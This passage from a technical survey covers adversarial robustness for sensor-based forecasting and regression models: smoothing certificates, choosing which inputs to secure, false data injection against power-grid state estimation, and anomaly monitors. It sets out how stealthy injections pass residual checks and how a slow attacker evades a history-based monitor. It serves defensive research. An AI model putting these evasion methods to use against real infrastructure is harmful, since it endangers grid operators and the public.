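| ADAPT, left turns | 1.17 | 2.95 | 1.16 | 1.43 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.12 | 6.34 | 0.53 | 4.88 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Smoothing helped ADAPT with almost no downside. On left turns, it made Trajectron++'s forecasts worse with and without an attack, and the best alternative setting reduced the error under attack only from 2.06 to 2.02 metres. On roundabouts, training Trajectron++ with the same control noise reduced its error under attack to 1.10 metres. However, every setting more than doubled Trajectron++'s ordinary error on roundabouts, which contradicts the abstract's claim that smoothing consistently improves robustness without compromising ordinary accuracy.

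### Certificates for restricted attackers

The smoothing certificates above cover every perturbation within a given ℓ2 distance of the input. An attacker who can change k inputs by at most c each can move the input by at most c√k, so a certificate with a radius of at least c√k covers the attack. For example, a radius of 2.15 for one of the age-estimation photographs covers an attacker who changes all 12,288 colour values by 0.019, or about 5 steps out of 255. It also covers any change to four of the values, because each can change by at most 1, giving a distance of at most 2.

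But the certificate also covers attacks that the real attacker cannot make. In the linear model with 100 weights of 0.1, an attacker who can change five inputs by up to 0.05 each can move the input by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.05 × √5, or about 0.112. The best attack of that size spreads the change over all 100 inputs and shifts the output by 0.112. The real attacker can shift it by only 0.025.

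The gap between the certificate and the true limit depends on which inputs the attacker controls. In the earlier concentrated model, the certificate for the same attacker is 0.257. If the attacker controls the five heavily weighted inputs, the true limit is 0.25, so the certificate is almost exact. If the attacker controls five of the lightly weighted inputs, the true limit is 0.013, so the certificate is about 20 times too large.

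A defender who knows the access set can fix this by adding noise only to those inputs and treating the others as fixed. In these examples, median smoothing then gives the exact limits of 0.025, 0.25 and 0.013. It should also reduce accuracy less, because the other inputs have no added noise. If the attacker can choose any five of the 100 inputs, there are about 75 million possible access sets, and checking each one is impractical. Voráček mentions variants of smoothing for sparse attacks, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes asymmetric variants that certify larger changes in some directions than in others.

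Another option is interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values that each layer can produce from a separate range for every input. An input outside the access set gets a range of zero width. Cullen and colleagues warn that the method requires special training and takes too much computation for large models or inputs, but a model with a hundred sensors may be small enough.

Ignoring physical rules creates a similar gap. In the earlier pipe example, a trusted meter forces the changes to the two flows to cancel. The true limit is 0.2, but an ℓ2 certificate that ignores the meter gives 0.45.

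### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their main objection is that a certificate describes the input the model receives, which an attacker may already have altered. An altered image can also have a certificate, which then guarantees that the wrong label is stable.

For a regression model, the certificate is still useful in this situation if the budget is right. If the town's reading is 32 °C and an attacker may have moved it by up to 2 °C, the certificate gives the same range as before, 500 to 580 megawatts, which must include the forecast for the real temperature. The operator can't tell which value in the range is right, but can plan for all of them. If the attacker could change the reading by 4 °C, the guarantee would no longer hold, and the operator couldn't tell this from the certificate.

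Cullen and colleagues also point out that a stable prediction can be wrong. Their example is a classifier that assigns the same label to everything and is therefore certified for every input, like the earlier model that always predicts 510 megawatts.

The certified budget may also not match what attackers do. A small rotation of an image can fall outside an ℓ2 certificate because it changes many pixels a lot, even though people hardly notice it. An attacker who can set a single sensor to any value can also exceed the certified radius, unless the radius covers the sensor's whole range. Users who hear the word "guaranteed" may overlook this and drop other protections.

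Publishing certificates can help attackers, because a certificate shows where an attack can't succeed and so narrows their search. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

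## Which inputs should a defender protect?

Research on image classifiers seldom considers protecting individual inputs, because an attacker who can alter part of a photograph can usually alter all of it. People who run sensor-based models can protect individual inputs by authenticating a data link, locking a cabinet or replacing an outside data feed with their own instrument. In the load-forecasting attacks that Chen and colleagues simulated, the input to protect would be the outside temperature data.

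The protection has to match how the attacker alters the input. For example, encrypting a thermometer's data link doesn't stop someone from heating the thermometer with a hairdryer.

### The protection game

Suppose the defender can afford to secure m inputs. The attacker then picks k of the remaining inputs and changes them to do as much damage as possible. The defender's problem is to

minimise over P [ max over K and δ of D(f(x + δ)) ]

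Here P is the set of m secured inputs, K is a set of k inputs outside P, and δ is zero outside K.

For a linear model with one output, the damage is the budget ε times the sum of the k largest absolute weights outside P. Suppose a demand forecast depends on five sensors with weights of 8, 6, 5, 2 and 1 megawatts per unit. The defender can secure two, and the attacker can change two others by up to one unit each.

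| Weights of the secured sensors | Weights the attacker uses | Largest shift (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 and 6 | 14 |
| 8 and 6 | 5 and 2 | 7 |
| 8 and 5 | 6 and 2 | 8 |
| 6 and 5 | 8 and 2 | 10 |
| 2 and 1 | 8 and 6 | 14 |

Securing the most sensitive inputs first is always optimal in this setting. If the defender has secured one input and left another with a larger weight exposed, securing the other one instead leaves the attacker with a smaller weight, which can never increase the damage. This holds for any number k of inputs the attacker can change, so the defender doesn't need to know k. If some sensor readings can change more than others, the defender should rank the sensors by weight times the largest possible change. If some sensors cost more to secure, a simple ranking can fail, because securing two cheap sensors may reduce the damage more than securing one expensive one.

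The benefit of securing a few inputs depends on how concentrated the model's sensitivity is. In the earlier concentrated model, securing the five heavy inputs out of 100 cuts the largest output change from a five-input attack from 0.25 to 0.013. In the equal-weight model, securing any five inputs leaves it at 0.025.

The ranking can also fail when inputs interact. Suppose the output is 4s + 3t + 10uv, all four inputs are normally zero, and the attacker can change two of them by up to 1. At the normal input, the model is most sensitive to s and doesn't respond to small changes in u or v alone. But if the defender secures s, the attacker can still shift the output by 10 by changing u and v together. Securing u instead limits the shift to 7.

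Even in a linear model, plausibility checks can make the benefit of securing one input depend on which others are secured. Suppose the output is 5a + 4b + 2c, the attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, and a check against a trusted meter requires any changes to a and b to cancel. If the defender secures the two most sensitive inputs, a and b, the attacker can still shift the output by 0.2 through c. Securing a and c prevents any shift, because b can't change unless a does.

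Without a ranking rule, the defender may have to search through combinations of protected and attacked inputs. If the defender secures 5 of 100 inputs and the attacker picks 5 of the rest, there are about 4 quadrillion of them. In *Centrality-based Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems*, Nguyen, Hertzberg and Teixeira (2026) study a similar game in which the defender chooses which nodes of a network to monitor and the attacker has to stay below the alarm threshold at each monitored node. Their exact method needs separate constraints for every set of nodes the attacker could strike, or 19,600 sets if it can strike 3 of 50. Their shortcut is to monitor the best-connected nodes. They report that this is much faster and loses an acceptable amount of protection, but they tested it on random networks with linear dynamics.

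### Rankings for learned models

Studies of learned forecasters have mostly focused on which sensors an attacker should choose. *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (2021) ranks each traffic sensor by how many sensors' forecasts go wrong by more than 5 km/h when an attacker targets that sensor. A defender could use the same score to choose which sensors to protect, because it captures effects that spread through the road network.

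Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, compared four ways of choosing five sensors, using two forecasting networks and two traffic datasets. Choosing the most sensitive sensors never gave the largest error. Choosing the sensors with the most road connections gave the largest error in three of the four tests, and choosing at random did in the fourth. This is only weak evidence against relying on sensitivity alone, because Zhang seems to have measured the error at the chosen sensors, so some of the differences may reflect how hard traffic is to forecast at each location.

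Benfield and colleagues measured how far their simulated attackers moved each feature of a wine. Residual sugar moved most, followed by pH and sulphur dioxide. They conclude that the features moved furthest are the most exploitable, but an attacker might also move a feature a long way because the model barely responds to it. A better test is to hold the feature fixed and rerun the attack.

The heat-exchanger results give a rough idea of what such a test might show. On three of the four models that Roy and colleagues attacked, securing only the inlet velocity and temperature would have blocked every successful one-input attack their search found. The attacker might then have found others that the search missed.

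### False data in power grids

Power engineers were working on continuous outputs, limited access and stealth before adversarial images became famous. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, attacked the calculation that a control centre uses to work out the state of its grid from meter readings. In the simplified linear version,

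z = Hx + e

where z lists the readings of p meters, x lists n unknown voltage angles, e is the meter error, and H is a matrix that depends on the grid's layout and power lines. The control centre computes the least-squares estimate

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W gives more weight to the more precise meters. It raises an alarm if the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ, because large residuals usually mean that some readings are wrong.

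Suppose the attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, where c is any vector of n numbers. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the list of differences between the readings and the estimate becomes

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The attack leaves the differences unchanged, so the alarm sounds only if it would have sounded without the attack. The estimate is wrong by c, which the attacker can make as large as they like. The attack works because the false readings match what the meters would show if the grid's state were x + c.

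Suppose the attacker in the earlier example of a pipe with two branches might also control the meter on the total. An attacker who controls only one of the three meters can't change its reading without making the branches no longer add up to the total. An attacker who controls any two can keep the sum correct, either by raising one branch and the total by the same amount or by raising one branch and lowering the other by the same amount.

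Control of any p − n + 1 meters is enough for an attack. The attacker must leave the other n − 1 readings unchanged, which puts n − 1 linear conditions on the n entries of c, so at least one nonzero c satisfies them all. An attacker who can choose the meters needs far fewer. The table shows results for five standard test grids.

| Test grid | Unknown angles (n) | Meters (p) | Any this many meters suffice | Enough if well chosen |
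|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus | 8 | 27 | 20 | 4 |
| 14-bus | 13 | 54 | 42 | 4 |
| 30-bus | 29 | 112 | 84 | 4 |
| 118-bus | 117 | 490 | 374 | 4 |
| 300-bus | 299 | 1,122 | 824 | 4 |

An attacker can stay hidden by changing only four meters, even in the largest grid, because most readings depend on only a few angles. If a bus (a connection point in the grid) is at the end of a single line, its angle affects only the power readings at the two ends of that line and at the two buses the line joins. But the attacker needs access to the right meters. With access to a random 30% of them, an attacker could find a hidden attack about 60% of the time on the 300-bus grid and 10% of the time on the 118-bus grid.

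The attacker also has to know H and alter the readings before the control centre uses them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both are difficult, but point out that a commercial mapping system already contained much of the layout of the North American grid.

### Securing a basic set

*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba et al., 2010) showed that securing a basic set of measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. A basic set is n meters whose readings determine the whole state. If the attacker can't change those readings, c must be zero. If the secured meters don't determine the state, the attacker can use some nonzero c that leaves their readings unchanged. In the pipe example, any two of the three meters form a basic set.

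The defender of the 300-bus grid therefore has to secure 299 well-chosen meters out of 1,122, even though an attacker needs only four. For a real grid with several thousand buses, *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) predicts that full protection would exceed any practical budget. A defender can start with the most important parts of the grid instead. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) presents methods for finding the cheapest set of meters that protects chosen state variables, and *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) lets the defender expand that set later. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) avoids checking every combination by using a greedy algorithm, which adds protection one step at a time.

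Protecting only some of the sensors can still help a detector. In the simulations in *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2023), giving the detector information about which sensors were secure increased the probability of detection by up to 30% at the same false-alarm rate.

Most of this work assumes that a secured meter is completely safe. *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation* (Deng, Xiao and Lu, 2015) calls this a very strong assumption and instead lets each meter's safety depend on how much the defender spends on it.

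### What carries over to learned models

The same attack works when the readings are a nonlinear function of the state, z = h(x) + e. The attacker adds h(x + c) − h(x), so the readings again match a possible state. This change depends on the grid's current state, x, so the attacker also needs to know x. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026) tests a neural network against stealthy attacks under the nonlinear grid equations and measures the error against the true state.

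If an attacker can make the readings exactly match those of another state, a better model won't help, because even a perfect estimator would return the false state. The defender needs at least one reading that the attacker can't change. This part of the power-grid work applies to neural networks as much as to least-squares estimators.

Protecting a basic set of readings gives a weaker guarantee for a neural network than for least squares. Any change to the readings can be written as a = Hc + r, where r increases the least-squares residual but doesn't affect the least-squares estimate. A neural network might respond strongly to r.

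Suppose a network trained on noiseless simulations of the pipe has learned to add 100 × (branch 1 + branch 2 − total) to its output. This error doesn't show up in the training data because the two branches always sum to the total there. If the defender secures both branch meters, they can check the least-squares estimate against those readings, but an attacker who lowers the total by 0.1 still adds 10 to the network's output. The residual test might not flag the attack, since a mismatch that small could be meter error.

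Many forecasting models also lack the redundancy that makes a basic set smaller than the full set. In load forecasting, the calendar and yesterday's demand don't determine tomorrow's temperature, so if an attacker can alter the temperature forecast, securing the other inputs won't reveal the change.

### Redundancy and independent checks

Extra sensors can supply the missing redundancy, but the benefit depends on how the model combines them. Suppose five thermometers read 29.8, 29.9, 30.0, 30.1 and 30.2 °C, and an attacker changes the first two to 50 °C. The average rises to 38.1 °C, while the median rises only to 30.2 °C. At 20 megawatts per degree, using the average produces an error of about 160 megawatts, and using the median produces an error of 4. The median fails if the attacker controls three of the five thermometers, so the extra thermometers add little protection if all five share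 one data link.

*Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025) adds a protective layer to a learned estimator and passes on readings only from the sensors it classifies as unattacked. In its tests, this worked almost as well as a method given a list of the attacked sensors. The attacker in those tests didn't know about the protection, which makes the result much less reassuring.

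Zhang tested VetTraffic, a cross-check for traffic forecasters, against an attacker who knew about it. VetTraffic compares each sensor's readings with those from sensors upstream and downstream, and gives the forecaster the resulting suspicion score as an extra input. The attacker fakes a traffic jam along a route of five sensors and can also alter the sensors next to the route to make the false slowdown look natural. The table shows the average error along the route, in miles per hour, for four of the 15 combinations of model and data.

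| Model and data | No defence | Standard adversarial training | Training on this attack | The same, plus VetTraffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, Bay Area | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Graph WaveNet, Los Angeles | 30.5 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 26.6 |
| STGCN, Bay Area | 47.3 | 45.5 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| STTN, Los Angeles | 29.3 | 30.7 | 20.9 | 21.8 |

VetTraffic reduced the error in 13 of the 15 cases, with a median reduction of about 12%. It runs on top of a model already trained on this attack, and in the Bay Area that training produced most of the total reduction in error, which weakens Zhang's claim that "distrust beats tolerance". The cross-check barely lowered accuracy on clean data, though this doesn't include any accuracy lost in the earlier training.

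In one Bay Area example, the attacker lowered the reported speeds from 68.7 to 58.6 mph. The undefended model predicted a jam at 31 mph, which would more than double the estimated travel time. The model trained on the attack predicted 53.9 mph, which would add about 26% to the travel time, and the one with VetTraffic predicted 60.3 mph, which would add about 13%.

These gains may shrink against a more determined attacker. When the attacker also tried to lower the suspicion score, the error for Graph WaveNet in the Bay Area rose from 11.9 to 13.6 mph, compared with 14.2 without VetTraffic. Zhang reports that the error also kept rising as the search got longer, from 5.1 after 10 steps to 23.8 after 80. The attacks in the table used 40 steps, so they probably weren't the strongest possible.

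A defender can also check a model's new predictions against its earlier ones. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) protects a model that estimates how many more cycles a jet engine will run before it fails. An engine's remaining life can't rise, and it can't fall by more than one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. The monitor compares each new estimate with recent estimates it accepted for the same engine, and passes suspicious cases to a person.

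On simulated engine data, the monitor reduced a hidden attacker's chance of triggering needless maintenance on a healthy engine from 52.9% to 4.6%, and the chance of hiding an imminent failure from 15.1% to zero. A simple range check stopped neither attack. The monitor required people to review 2.7% of the unattacked cases.

A patient attacker can still evade the monitor by moving the estimate a little at a time, because each false estimate the monitor accepts becomes part of the reference for the next. When the monitor stored only five estimates, such an attacker could trigger needless maintenance 86.8% of the time. At an assumed $45 per review, this version added $1.33 to the cost of each decision. A stricter setting raised the added cost to $7.44 and reduced the attacker's success rate only to 77.5%. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that stopping this attacker requires a reference that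 the attacker can't influence. Securing a few sensors and using them to check the others would provide one.

A physics solver could also serve as a reference for checking the network's output. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* argues that a small false change to the inputs barely changes a solver's answer but can greatly change a neural operator's. A large gap between the two answers would therefore expose an attack that exploits the network's flaws. It wouldn't expose false readings that imitate another real state, because the solver would use the same readings. Since each heat-exchanger simulation takes at least 45 minutes, the solver would be practical only for occasional checks.

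### Limits built into the model

A developer can also limit the damage by restricting the model's output. If a town's demand forecast must stay between 400 and 600 megawatts, no attack can cause an error above 100 megawatts when the true demand is 500. But the operator in the earlier example leaves the second generating unit off whenever the forecast falls below 475.7 megawatts, so an attacker can cause a shortage without pushing the forecast down to 400. The upper limit also makes the forecast at least 20 megawatts too low on a record hot day when the town needs 620.

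POD-DeepONet restricts its output to a few fixed patterns, but this caps the error only if the developer also limits how much of each pattern the model can use.

Built-in limits can also make a model look safer than it is by blocking the gradients that an attack needs. *LogiC-Diff* (2026), which builds a projection into a forecaster, therefore gives the attacker an approximate gradient through the projection. It also tests an attack that uses only the model's outputs and another that changes related data series instead of the one being forecast.
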